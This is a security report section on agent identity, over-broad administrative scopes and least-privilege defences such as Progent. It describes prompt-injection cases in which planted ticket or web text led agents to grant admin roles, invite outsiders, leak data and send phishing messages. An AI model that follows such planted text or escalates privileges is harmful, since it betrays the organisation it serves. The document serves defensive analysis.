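An agent that acts as the requesting user can't do anything that the user couldn't do. This limits a junior employee's agent significantly, but an administrator's agent could still assign roles or remove members after reading a malicious instruction in a ticket. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that services often can't distinguish such an agent from the user. In the Slack example, the log would show that the employee had invited Fred.

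A service account belongs to software instead of a person. One set of credentials conveniently serves everybody, but the account's permissions have to cover the most demanding request anyone might make. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that these accounts often have long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. They are particularly unsuitable for agents, because an agent chooses its actions based on text its developers never saw.

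Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, presented at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes a month-long test attack that found the confused deputy problem in two agents already in use. One was an IT and security assistant called Saturday, and the other was an assistant for software developers called DevBot. Both agents acted through over-privileged service accounts instead of using the requesting user's permissions. This is close to Hardy's original case, since a legitimate user could benefit from the program's authority.

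Beede also got an agent to post a phishing message to an all-staff channel. In another finding, access to GitHub continued after a user had withdrawn consent by explicitly disconnecting it. These faults do occur outside simulations, though two agents are too few to show how common they are.

In Slack threads with several participants, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Replacing the service account with a user's credential might not fix this, because the agent would still have to decide which participant it was working for and who could see its reply. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions, and recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. In a busy channel, this could leave the agent with access to very little.

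An agent can instead have its own identity and act under a delegation from a user. The service then receives a token that names the user and the agent separately, as *AI Identity* (2026) describes. If one agent passes work to another, the token in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) records each agent in the chain. A company investigating Fred's invitation could then see that an agent had sent it, and for whom.

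Delegation can also limit the damage. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), Alice's agents may read a design document, but changing the code requires a separate delegation. A malicious document can't cause a code change unless someone has delegated access to the code. This protection disappears once an agent has both kinds of permission, like the Slack agent, which could read web pages and manage members. A token that correctly named the employee and the agent would still have allowed the invitation.

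To stop it, the token would have to record what the employee had asked for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes tokens that specify the task, the tools and kinds of action it needs, and an expiry time. A token for reading one web page would not cover invitations, but one for an onboarding task would have to, so the service would also need a record of whom the employee had agreed to invite.

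## Administrative access in collaboration software

A hijacked agent can post a message or invite a stranger, and both calls may pass the same kind of permission check. The invitation is an administrative action and is usually more dangerous.

### How administrative actions differ from messages

If an agent emails a customer list to a competitor, nobody can take it back, but the competitor learns only what the message contained. An invitation gives an outsider access that continues after the agent has finished, including to messages written later. An app that invites someone can also choose which channels that person joins, according to Slack's *Managing users*, a guide for developers. The company can remove the outsider later, but by then they may have read a great deal.

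Cancelling the agent's token doesn't reverse these changes, so a new member keeps their access and a removed employee remains locked out until somebody notices. Slack will also reinstate a person who has left a workspace if an app assigns them to it again, so a single API call could restore access that a company had deliberately withdrawn.

An attacker who tricks an agent into making them an administrator can then invite, remove and promote people themselves, without deceiving the agent again. They keep the role even if the company later makes the agent safer.

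Settings can affect many people at once. Slack lets a company restrict a private channel to certain groups of staff. When an app links the first group to a channel, Slack removes every current member who isn't in that group and doesn't automatically add the group's members. A single call that links the wrong group could therefore empty the channel.

The line between administrative and ordinary actions isn't always clear. Slack notes that any member of a private channel can typically add anyone else from the workspace. Slack treats this as an ordinary member's choice, even though it changes who can read the channel. A company worried about hijacking should therefore consider who gains access from an action, as well as whether its scope has "admin" in the name.

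Another reason to treat administrative powers separately is that many powerful features "assume a human administrator with careful intent", according to Microsoft's documentation on agents. A person who found a request in a ticket to make a stranger an administrator would probably ask why, but an agent with the same rights might do it within seconds. Microsoft also warns that agents work at a scale that people don't.

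### Slack's administrative scopes

In Slack, a single scope, `admin.users:write`, covers most of these actions. An app with this scope can invite people to a workspace, assign existing users to it, remove them, and make someone an admin, an owner or a regular user. A company that wants an agent only to invite new employees must therefore also give it the ability to make them owners. According to Slack's *admin.users.setAdmin method*, the call that promotes a user can make them an admin of a single workspace or of the whole organisation.

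Slack offers administrative scopes only on its Enterprise plans, which are for organisations with many workspaces. Only an admin or owner of the organisation can grant these scopes to an app, and they must install the app for the entire organisation rather than for a single workspace. Slack's *admin.apps:read scope* confirms that the administrative tools reach across all of the organisation's workspaces.

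According to the same page, if an app with `admin.apps:read` and `admin.apps:write` starts to approve or restrict app installations across an organisation, Slack turns off the usual approval screen and leaves the decisions to that app. An agent with this access could decide which other agents employees may connect.

Ordinary apps face much looser rules. According to Slack's *Set organization-level policies for apps*, members of an Enterprise organisation can by default install any app in the workspaces they belong to, though the organisation's owners can require approval. An employee may therefore not need approval to connect an agent that reads and posts messages, but can't give it `admin.users:write`.

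Slack's own MCP server provides only ordinary, non-administrative access. It has no tool for inviting people to a workspace or removing them, and none of its tools needs an administrative scope.

This makes AgentLAB's Slack case somewhat less likely in practice than in the simulation. To give an agent the same tools through Slack's administrative interface, someone senior would have to install a suitable app, and someone would have to connect it to an agent that also reads web pages. A company might well do both to automate onboarding. Ravenna's tool for adding existing users to a workspace appears to use this kind of access.

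The scopes on an app's token don't limit agents that operate a web browser, because these agents click through Slack's website as the person who is signed in. If an administrator uses such an agent, it can presumably reach the administrator's pages too.

### Microsoft's and Google's permissions

Apps reach the data in Microsoft 365 through an interface called Microsoft Graph, which has two types of permission. With a "delegated" permission, an app acts for a signed-in user and can't do anything that user couldn't do. With an "application" permission, it acts without a signed-in user and isn't limited by any user's own access. For example, an app with delegated permission to read all files can read only those its signed-in user can open, while an app with the application version can read every file in the organisation.

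A delegated permission to manage roles is therefore dangerous mainly when an administrator is using the agent, while an application permission to manage roles is dangerous no matter who is using the agent. Only two kinds of administrator can approve the application permission.

The permission with the clearest administrative power is `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory`, which lets an app add people to the company's administrative roles and remove them. Microsoft requires an administrator's consent for both versions and warns that an app with such a permission can grant more privileges to itself, to other apps or to any user.

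Microsoft has been dividing some of its broad permissions into smaller ones. Until recently, an app that created user accounts needed `User.ReadWrite.All`, which gives full control of all accounts. *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (Office 365 IT Pros, August 2026) reported that such an app can now use `User.Create`, and that an app which only edits accounts can use `User.ReadUpdate.All`. A company has to know about the new permissions to use them, and Office 365 IT Pros advise assigning someone to watch for more.

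Domain-wide delegation in Google Workspace lets a company give an app access to its employees' data without asking each employee. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* explains that only a super administrator can set this up. The administrator can grant the app any of Google's scopes, and each scope applies to all of the company's users. A company can also require a second super administrator to approve the arrangement.

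A company that uses this to let an agent add calendar events gives it write access to everyone's calendar, though not administrative power. If the company suspects that someone has hijacked the agent, narrowing the list of scopes can take up to 24 hours to take effect. Deleting the app's authorisation stops the agent immediately, along with any legitimate work that depends on it.

| Service | Permission | What it allows | Who can grant it | Reach |
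|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | `admin.users:write` | Inviting, assigning, removing and promoting users | An admin or owner of the organisation | Every workspace |
| Microsoft 365 | `RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory` | Adding people to administrative roles and removing them | A senior administrator | The company's directory |
| Microsoft 365 | `User.ReadWrite.All` | Full control of user accounts | A senior administrator | All accounts |
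| Google Workspace | Domain-wide delegation | Whatever scopes the administrator lists | A super administrator | All users' data |

In all three products, a hijacked agent can't get administrative access through an ordinary employee's consent screen. Someone with authority must have granted that access beforehand or be using the agent themselves. The grants are broad, so an administrator who approves one for a modest purpose gives the agent far more access than that purpose needs.

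### Powers that Microsoft withholds from agents

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID system gives an AI agent its own identity in a company's directory and limits the roles and permissions that administrators can give that identity. The agent can't become a Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator. Microsoft also blocks some permissions, including `User.ReadWrite.All`, and administrators can't override the block. Agents can't hold roles that a company has designed itself or join the groups through which people receive roles.

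According to the same documentation, agents can have only "lower privileged roles (such as a reader role)", but its list of permitted roles includes Teams Administrator, Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, whose holders manage a company's chat, email or shared files. Microsoft doesn't let agents hold the most powerful roles in the directory, but a hijacked agent with one of these administrator roles could still change settings for everyone at the company who uses that service.

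*Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), by the security firm Compass Security, describes an outside test of Microsoft's block on agent permissions. The firm tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions across 79 services and interfaces. Microsoft refused 97 and allowed 944, including six that Compass Security considers dangerous. Some of those six apply to role assignments.

The six matter more than the 944, since most permissions have nothing to do with administration and Microsoft never meant to block them. Microsoft says it aims to prevent agents from receiving powers that would let them escalate their own access, and power over role assignments can let them do that. The tests date from spring 2026, and Microsoft notes that its lists will change, so it may have closed some of these gaps since.

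The rules also cover only agents that a company has registered as agents. They presumably don't apply to an agent that runs on an ordinary application's credential, because Microsoft Graph would treat it like any other application.

### The ServiceNow ticket

The best-documented example of how an agent in a real product can go from reading text to taking administrative actions comes from ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use for internal support tickets. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published tests of Now Assist, ServiceNow's system of AI agents. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research on business software, found that text in a ticket could lead one agent to enlist another and use its powers.

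Costello set up two built-in ServiceNow agents in a chat that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorizes support tickets. The other can read, create and update records, including tickets. Costello also created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

A low-privileged user filed a ticket falsely claiming that another task had to be done first. When the administrator had the sorting agent process the ticket, the agent accepted the claim. It couldn't do the extra task itself, so the system found the record-management agent and passed the task on. That agent opened a ticket the user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

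This test resulted in a leak. In further tests, AppOmni used more complex text to get an agent to give a malicious user the admin role. On a system that could send email, an agent also sent company information to an outside address.

The role assignment is the most serious result, but AppOmni describes it in a single sentence and doesn't give the number of attempts, the success rate or the exact tools the agent had. The test shows that this outcome was possible on ServiceNow's platform, but not how often a similar ticket would succeed.

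Part of the explanation is that, by default, the agents act with the permissions of the person who started the conversation. If a junior employee had asked for the ticket to be sorted, ServiceNow should have refused to open the restricted ticket or assign the role. The attacker needed an administrator to use the agent, but an administrator might well sort tickets every day. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, where the misused authority is an administrator's rather than a licence to write files.

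The attacker also needed to control very little compared with AgentLAB's Slack case. The attack required only an account with no special rights and one ticket, and companies want people to file tickets.

#### The default settings

Three defaults allowed the agents to work together:

- **The language model.** Customers could choose between two models, and both supported what ServiceNow calls agent discovery, in which the system looks for another agent when the current one can't finish a job.
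- **Teams.** ServiceNow automatically put agents into one team if a company made them available in the same chat, and agents in a team can call on each other.
- **Visibility.** Once a company published an agent, others on its team could find it unless somebody turned this off.

Each of these is convenient, but together they gave an agent whose own tools could do little harm access to whatever its teammates could do. A company that checked the sorting agent's tools would have found nothing alarming. AppOmni thinks many administrators didn't know their agents were in a team.

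The attack also worked only if the agents' tools could run without asking a person first. AppOmni doesn't make clear which of the tools in its tests ran this way by default in ServiceNow. When AppOmni later wrote up a different flaw, it reported that the same record-management agent asked for confirmation before creating a record. A company that kept all the default settings might therefore have been asked to confirm at least some of these changes.

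ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests but did not stop the leak. This is consistent with the results for other filters when the planted text looks like part of the job. AppOmni tested only a few attacks, all of its own design, so the results are poor evidence of how much the feature blocks in general.

#### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow told AppOmni the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello largely agreed about the cause. The Hacker News quotes him as calling the discovery alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options.

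The reply is reasonable for each part of the system taken separately. ServiceNow intended agents to find each other, share work and act with the user's rights, but it surely didn't intend to let a stranger use a ticket to choose who becomes an administrator. Every permission check passed and the software worked as designed, even though the administrator had asked only for a ticket to be sorted.

ServiceNow treated the behaviour as intended, which left its customers to address it. They could require a person's approval before agents use powerful tools, or put agents with different jobs into separate teams. Both take work, and a company first has to learn about the problem.

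AppOmni has a commercial interest in making the defaults sound dangerous. It sells AgentGuard, which watches ServiceNow agents for suspicious behaviour, and advertises it in the article describing the attack. But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour AppOmni described, which is good evidence that the basic account is right. The news reports add less support because they retell AppOmni's findings and don't describe independent tests.

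### Cases with another way in

In two other cases, an agent ended up working for an attacker inside workplace software, but neither attacker got in by planting text for someone's agent to read. A short summary can omit this difference and make both cases look like the ServiceNow ticket.

#### CVE-2025-12420

In October 2025, AppOmni found a more conventional flaw in ServiceNow's platform. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reports that someone who hadn't signed in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

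An attacker who impersonated an administrator could also give orders to ServiceNow's agents. In a demonstration, AppOmni used the built-in record-management agent to create a new account and give it the admin role, which was enough to take over the whole system.

AppOmni describes a similar result in the ticket tests, which involved the same agent. Here, though, the attacker didn't disguise the task, which was to create an account. The fault lay in ServiceNow's software, which had accepted the attacker as an administrator, so the request appeared to come from that administrator. Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented this. The agent's requests for confirmation didn't prevent it either, because the software accepted the attacker's approval as the administrator's.

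The agent made the flaw worse. AppOmni judges that impersonation alone posed a relatively small risk, mainly that an attacker could send convincing messages to support staff. The agent let the attacker turn a false identity in a chat into a permanent account with full rights. MITRE's catalogue accordingly lists the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and a week later ServiceNow had repaired most of the systems it hosts, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run the software themselves had to install updates. ServiceNow also changed the affected credentials and removed the record-management agent from customers' systems. The ticket demonstration had used the same agent, and AppOmni points out that customers can still build similarly powerful ones.

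#### The forged ChatGPT agent

In July 2026, the AI security firm Zenity Labs described a flaw in ChatGPT's workspace agents, which companies can connect to their email, chat and files. An attacker could use a tampered link to create a new agent under an employee's account. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the agent took on the employee's identity and existing app permissions, and skipped the approval steps meant to protect sensitive actions. The agent then checked for new instructions from the attacker every five minutes.

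The agent belonged to the attacker from the start and worked as intended when it followed the attacker's instructions. This isn't agent hijacking, because the attacker didn't divert an agent from its user's task. The flaw was that the platform treated the agent as if the employee had created it.

In Zenity's tests, the agent mapped the company's people and projects. It found passwords posted in Slack and confidential documents, including a list of employees and their pay. It also sent colleagues a phishing message from the employee's Teams account, and the testers had it prepare a request to approve a $242,500 transfer.

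None of the tasks Zenity lists changed anyone's role or membership. The agent had the employee's permissions, and ordinary employees can't normally make those changes. The damage was still severe, and the agent kept working after the employee had closed the page. That kind of persistence is one of the things that make administrative actions dangerous. A company that protects only its administrative scopes would still be exposed to most of this damage.

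Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Like AppOmni, Zenity sells agent security, and its description of the agent as a malicious "insider" is partly marketing. The quick fix suggests OpenAI took the flaw itself seriously.

| | ServiceNow ticket | CVE-2025-12420 | Forged ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | Text in a ticket | Impersonating a user | A tampered link |
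| Whether planted text diverted an agent | Yes | No | No |
| Administrative change in the tests | Admin role for a malicious user | New account with the admin role | None listed |
| Vendor's response | Clearer documentation | Updates, new credentials, agent removed | Fixed in four days |

### Attacks outside tests

The ServiceNow ticket, the impersonation flaw and the forged agent all come from researchers looking for weaknesses. So do Beede's findings about Saturday and DevBot, two agents that were in real use but faced a test attack. These cases show what an attacker could have done but provide little evidence about actual attacks.

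In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Developing such tools does not mean that criminals have used them successfully, let alone to change roles in a company's workspace.

ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence that anyone exploited the impersonation flaw before the October fix. On 14 January 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added an assessment to the flaw's entry in MITRE's catalogue, listing exploitation as "none". Both statements cover only that flaw, not the ticket attack, and a vendor that considers a behaviour intended has less reason to search its records for abuse of it.

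None of these cases is a confirmed incident in which a criminal planted text, a company's agent read it, and the agent then changed someone's membership or role. The closest is AppOmni's test, which went through the same steps on a real product but under the researcher's control.

Such an incident would also be hard to recognise, because the records might show the role change as the administrator's own. Investigators would have to connect it to a ticket the agent had read earlier, which might look like hundreds of others. AppOmni suggests comparing the task a user gave with the tools the agent then used. If a company has kept records of both, this comparison would quickly expose an agent that assigned a role while sorting tickets.

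## Least privilege for an agent's tools

In AppOmni's tests on ServiceNow, text in a ticket led agents to give a malicious user the admin role. Sorting tickets doesn't require assigning roles, so a company could remove that ability from its ticket-sorting agents. A false claim in a ticket might still mislead an agent, but the agent would have no tool for acting on it.

This approach follows the principle of least privilege, which computer scientists worked out about fifty years ago for programs and their human users.

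### The principle

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that every program and every user work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The idea came from Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the 1975 paper grew out of a 1974 article in which Saltzer listed five design principles from Multics. The 1974 wording, which Seamons (2017) reproduces in lecture slides, covered every program but only "privileged" users, and the 1975 paper extended it to all users.

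Saltzer and Schroeder give two main reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. They describe an airline whose reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name, while only boarding staff can print a flight's full passenger list. A stranger who deceives a reservation clerk therefore can't get the list from that clerk.

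For an agent, a company has to settle five things: which tools the agent can call, with which arguments, on which objects, for how long, and under whose identity. The answers depend on the task:

| | Reporting on a web page | Inviting a new employee |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The page reader | The ticket reader and the invitation tool |
| Arguments | The address the user gave | The employee's email address and an ordinary member's role |
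| Objects | That website | One workspace and the channels a manager approved |
| Time | Until the agent delivers its report | Until the invitation goes out |
| Identity | The employee who asked | The agent itself, acting for the manager |

Arguments are the values passed in a single call, and objects are the things a credential can reach. Slack's administrative scope is too broad to enforce most of the narrower grant in the right-hand column, because it allows promoting people as well as inviting them. A company that wants the narrower grant has to enforce it in the invitation tool or in a program between the agent and Slack.

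Time limits on permissions do little against an attack that finishes within one task, because the agent makes all its calls before the permissions expire. They help more against memory poisoning, if the permissions have expired by the time the planted text takes effect.

### Related ideas

Separation of duties divides a power between two parties. Saltzer and Schroeder call it separation of privilege and compare it to a safe-deposit box with two keys, which "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can open. An agent that reads web pages has no tool for sending invitations under least privilege. An onboarding agent can have one, but separation of duties requires a manager to approve each invitation.

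Sandboxing runs a program in a closed environment so that the program can't damage the computer or network around it. Sandboxing offers little protection against a false invitation, which is an ordinary request to Slack. A sandbox that blocked all requests to Slack would also stop the agent's legitimate work there.

"Least agency" is a newer term from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its first such list for agents. The security company Aikido summarises least agency as giving agents only the autonomy they need for "safe, bounded tasks". Auth0, which sells login software, also treats autonomy as what the term adds to least privilege. For example, two agents can have the same permission to invite people, but the one that has to ask first has less agency.

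In practice, least agency and least privilege overlap. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack* (2026) lists disabling unneeded tools and restricting access to data under least agency, but both are also ordinary least-privilege measures.

### The argument for narrow permissions

The case for applying least privilege to agents has three premises:

- Outsiders will sometimes succeed in deceiving an agent.
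- An agent can't use a permission it doesn't have.
- A company can know beforehand which permissions a task needs.

If all three are true, a company should grant only the permissions the task needs.

Strong evidence supports the first premise. Even GPT-6 Astra followed 0.21% of planted attacks in OpenAI's tests, and an attacker can usually try again.

The second premise is true only if the software checks every request, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. An agent can also gain permissions it didn't start with. In AppOmni's tests, the sorting agent got another agent to do what it couldn't do itself. In Hossen's tests, a browser agent approved new access on a consent screen.

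Saltzer and Schroeder write that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, one has to check O'Hara's current access and also whether O'Hara could change the file's permissions, or change who is able to change them. For the same reason, a company should treat an agent that can assign roles as if it already had every role it could assign to itself.

The third premise is the weakest. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has asked how least privilege can work for agents whose "required actions might not be fully predictable". *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* quotes this phrase from NIST's draft paper.

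*ROPE* sorts 57 user tasks from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel settings by how much the user's request specifies. In 25, the user names the action and every detail. In 26, the agent has to find a detail, such as an account number, in a place the user mentioned. In the other six, the user leaves the choice of action to text that someone else wrote. So for 51 of the 57 tasks, a company could tell from the request what kind of action to allow, but for 26 of those it couldn't yet fill in all the arguments.

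Even if all three premises hold, narrow permissions don't prevent every attack. In the refund case and some AgentDojo cases, the user's task already required the tools that the attacker needed.

### The web page under three grants

The example of the employee who asks for a report on a web page shows what each added permission allows. In AgentLAB's version of the attack, the agent read a page, a colleague's inbox and a second page, then invited, added and removed an outsider.

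| The agent's tools | How far the attack could get | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Web reading | Both web pages, but not the inbox | A false report |
| Slack reading added | The inbox and both pages | A leak of Slack messages |
| Slack administration added | All six calls | An outsider joins, or an employee loses access |

The outsider can still deceive an agent that can only read web pages. The agent might visit the second page and tell the employee that the company requires a membership change. That could do harm if the employee believed it, but a person would have to make the change.

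Reading Slack changes nothing in the workspace, but an agent that can also open strangers' web pages could leak private messages without any tool for posting or inviting. Opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can carry information out. *ROPE* therefore counts AgentDojo's page reader among the six tools in the Slack setting that need checking, along with those for invitations and removals.

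Adversa AI describes this as a combination of three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Reading web pages provides the last two, and reading Slack adds the first. A company that reviewed each permission separately could miss the danger. The company could reduce the risk by letting the page reader open only the address the employee gave, which would also keep the agent away from the attacker's second page.

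If the agent also has Slack administration rights, it can complete the whole attack. Nothing in the employee's request justifies granting those rights, and the company can tell that without predicting every step of the task.

An onboarding agent is harder to restrict because it needs to invite people. The company can still withhold the tool for removing members, limit new accounts to an ordinary role, and accept only the names and channels a manager approved. An attacker might then exploit a weakness in the approval process to get an invitation, but couldn't use the agent to become an administrator.

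### Writing permissions for each request

A company could write these rules by hand for a few routine jobs, but a general-purpose agent gets a different request every time. The simplest automatic method is a tool filter, which uses a language model to list the tools a request needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. The filter doesn't restrict the arguments the agent passes to the remaining tools, so an agent that needs to send one message can send any message to anyone.

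*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise method, in which a policy lists rules that allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments. One rule might allow the agent to read the page at a single address, and another might allow it to send Slack messages to a single person. Ordinary code checks each call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows. It then normally returns an error message so the agent can try something else.

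A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. At that point it hasn't read anything from outsiders, so planted text can't influence it. Many tasks need more than the first policy allows, so the model can propose changes as the agent works.

In the paper's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
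2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails in the user's Slack. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack name and send a Slack message.
3. Once the agent has found the Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow messages to that name only.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to send the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the call.
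5. The agent posts the summary to Slack as the user wanted.

The change in step 2 gives the agent more freedom, while the change in step 3 takes some away. Progent has to distinguish the two kinds of change reliably, because a planted instruction could lead the model to propose a dangerous one.

A change from policy P to policy P′ is a narrowing if P already allows every tool call that P′ allows, and an expansion otherwise. Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would allow and P would block. The change takes effect automatically if the solver finds none, and needs approval otherwise.

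Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can shrink but can't grow without an approval. This is a mathematical guarantee about the policy and doesn't depend on the language model resisting deception, but it doesn't ensure that an approval was wise.

In the Slack case, a false prerequisite is effectively a claim that the agent needs more permissions. The web page might lead the model to propose adding the invitation tool, but the solver would mark the change as an expansion. A company that rejects all expansions would stop the attack there. If the company leaves the decision to a person, that person only has to decide whether an agent reading a web page should be able to invite people, which is much easier than checking whether the page's claim is true.

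The same rule would also block the legitimate expansion at step 2 of the email example. A company that accepts all expansions avoids this problem, but relies on the model to recognize the planted text.

### Progent's own results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the model writing the policy. They automatically accepted every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

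When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. A policy written before the agent had read anything thus prevented most attacks, which supports the third premise for AgentDojo's tasks. But Shi and colleagues made the prediction easier by always allowing read-only tools they considered non-sensitive, so the model mainly had to predict which changes the task required.

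When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that approval adds little work. That percentage may understate the work, because an update that leaves the policy unchanged counts as a narrowing, and a task with many updates could still interrupt its user once or twice.

Progent also helped models that were already fairly resistant. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without it and 0.5% with it. Narrow permissions can therefore add to the protection that better training provides, although all the models in these tests are now old.

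*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that planted text in a tool result might lead an update to loosen the rules. The solver prevents the second problem only if someone rejects bad expansions of the agent's permissions, and nobody did so in most of Shi and colleagues' tests.

Progent also doesn't cover agents that click through a graphical interface, because a click doesn't have a tool name and arguments for the rules to check. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the task's own permissions. The refund case might be one of these, unless the policy listed exactly which orders the agent could refund.

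### Results on harder tasks

*ROPE*, published in August 2026, tests Progent and a tool filter on longer attacks and less predictable tasks. It presents a competing defence, so its developers had an interest in showing the weaknesses of earlier ones. But they found that Progent did little to reduce the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo's simpler tasks.

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without an attack, averaged over three models.

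| What the user left open | Tasks | No defence | Tool filter | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 66.7% | 41.3% | 65.3% |
| A detail | 26 | 75.6% | 50.0% | 67.9% |
| The action itself | 6 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 50.0% |

Task completion fell further under Progent as users left more open, which would be expected if the difficulty is knowing permissions beforehand. The last row comes from only 18 runs, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain. The tool filter's averages are low mainly because Gemini-2.5-Flash completed only about a tenth of the tasks with the filter on. The filter reduced task completion much less for the other two models.

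The staged attacks from AgentLAB were a harder test of security. Progent lowered their success rate from 71.0% to 8.7% on GPT-4o-mini (a reduction of about 88%) and from 69.8% to 15.1% on Qwen3-235B (about 78%). A 15.1% success rate is still high if the attacker can try again.

On Qwen3-235B with Progent, a single planted command also succeeded in 20.6% of cases when the user had left out a detail, so staging may not be the main reason for the remaining failures. If a policy has to allow a payment before anyone knows the right account number, an attacker may be able to supply the wrong one.

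Gemini-2.5-Flash was the only model on which the tool filter stopped every staged attack. With the filter on, that agent completed 13.2% of its ordinary tasks, which means much of its safety came from doing very little.

Both defences did badly on AgentDyn, whose tasks all require the agent to follow helpful instructions it finds along the way:

| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, tool filter | Completed, Progent | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, tool filter | Attacked, Progent |
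|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 49.6% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 37.4% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 50.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 61.8% | 7.0% | 17.1% |

The "completed" columns give task completion without an attack, and the "attacked" columns give the attack success rate for a single planted command. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent cut completed tasks from 28 of 60 to four (6.7%). That rate may be slightly too low, because the agent completed 11.5% of its tasks in the runs with an attack, which repeat each task several times. At either rate, the agent would be nearly useless for this kind of work.

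Vague requests can't fully explain the failures. In 22 of the 60 tasks, the user names the action and every detail, so an agent that completed only four tasks must have failed at least 18 of those 22. Without a defence, agents completed almost half of them on average. Even a request that fully describes the goal may not mention intermediate steps, such as visiting the login page or retrieving an emailed passcode.

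The third premise is therefore roughly true for simple tasks but false for many realistic ones. A person might recover some of the lost work by approving legitimate expansions of the agent's access, but would have to be available whenever a task took an unexpected turn.

A company often knows some things an agent will never need, even if it doesn't know everything the agent will need. For example, web research and ticket sorting don't require anyone to assign roles, however many unexpected steps they involve. Removing administrative tools from agents that do this work should barely reduce how much they complete.

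Progent supports this with fixed rules that a company writes by hand and that the language model's policies can't override. In the main tests on AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues deliberately left out rules forbidding tools, so their results and those from AgentDyn mostly measure the harder job of predicting a whole task. A few fixed prohibitions wouldn't protect against a false refund, but they would prevent most of the administrative actions that a web page or ticket might prompt.

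### Small teams of agents

Limiting one agent's tools isn't enough if it can call on other agents in its team, as ServiceNow's ticket-sorting agent did. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams that can each do only one specific task. If the ticket-sorting and record-management agents had been in separate teams, the system would have found no agent to open the restricted ticket or copy its contents. The sorting agent could still have accepted the false prerequisite, but the attack would have stopped there.

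Putting agents in smaller teams doesn't change whose authority they use, so a team that updates records for an administrator can still do so with an administrator's rights. AppOmni accepts that separating agents this way leaves some risk, but says it limits the harm to what the team's own agents can do.

Planted text might also move between teams. If the sorting agent copies part of a ticket into a summary that another team's agent reads, that agent could be deceived without any direct contact between the two. A company would have to check which records the teams share as well as which agents can call each other.

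AppOmni doesn't measure how much separation helps, but an experiment by Shi and colleagues gives a little evidence. They divided AgentDojo's work between a coordinator and six specialists, including one for Slack and one for the web. Both the attack success rate and the number of completed tasks were slightly lower than with a single agent. Shi and colleagues think the division made it harder for attacks to spread and for the agents to coordinate. The coordinator could still call on every specialist, so the separation was much weaker than what AppOmni recommends.

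Adding Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the group of agents. Shi and colleagues applied one policy to the whole group because every agent worked for the same user. They suggest separate policies where agents serve different people or have very different permissions, as a ticket sorter and a role administrator would.

### Excess permissions and official guidance

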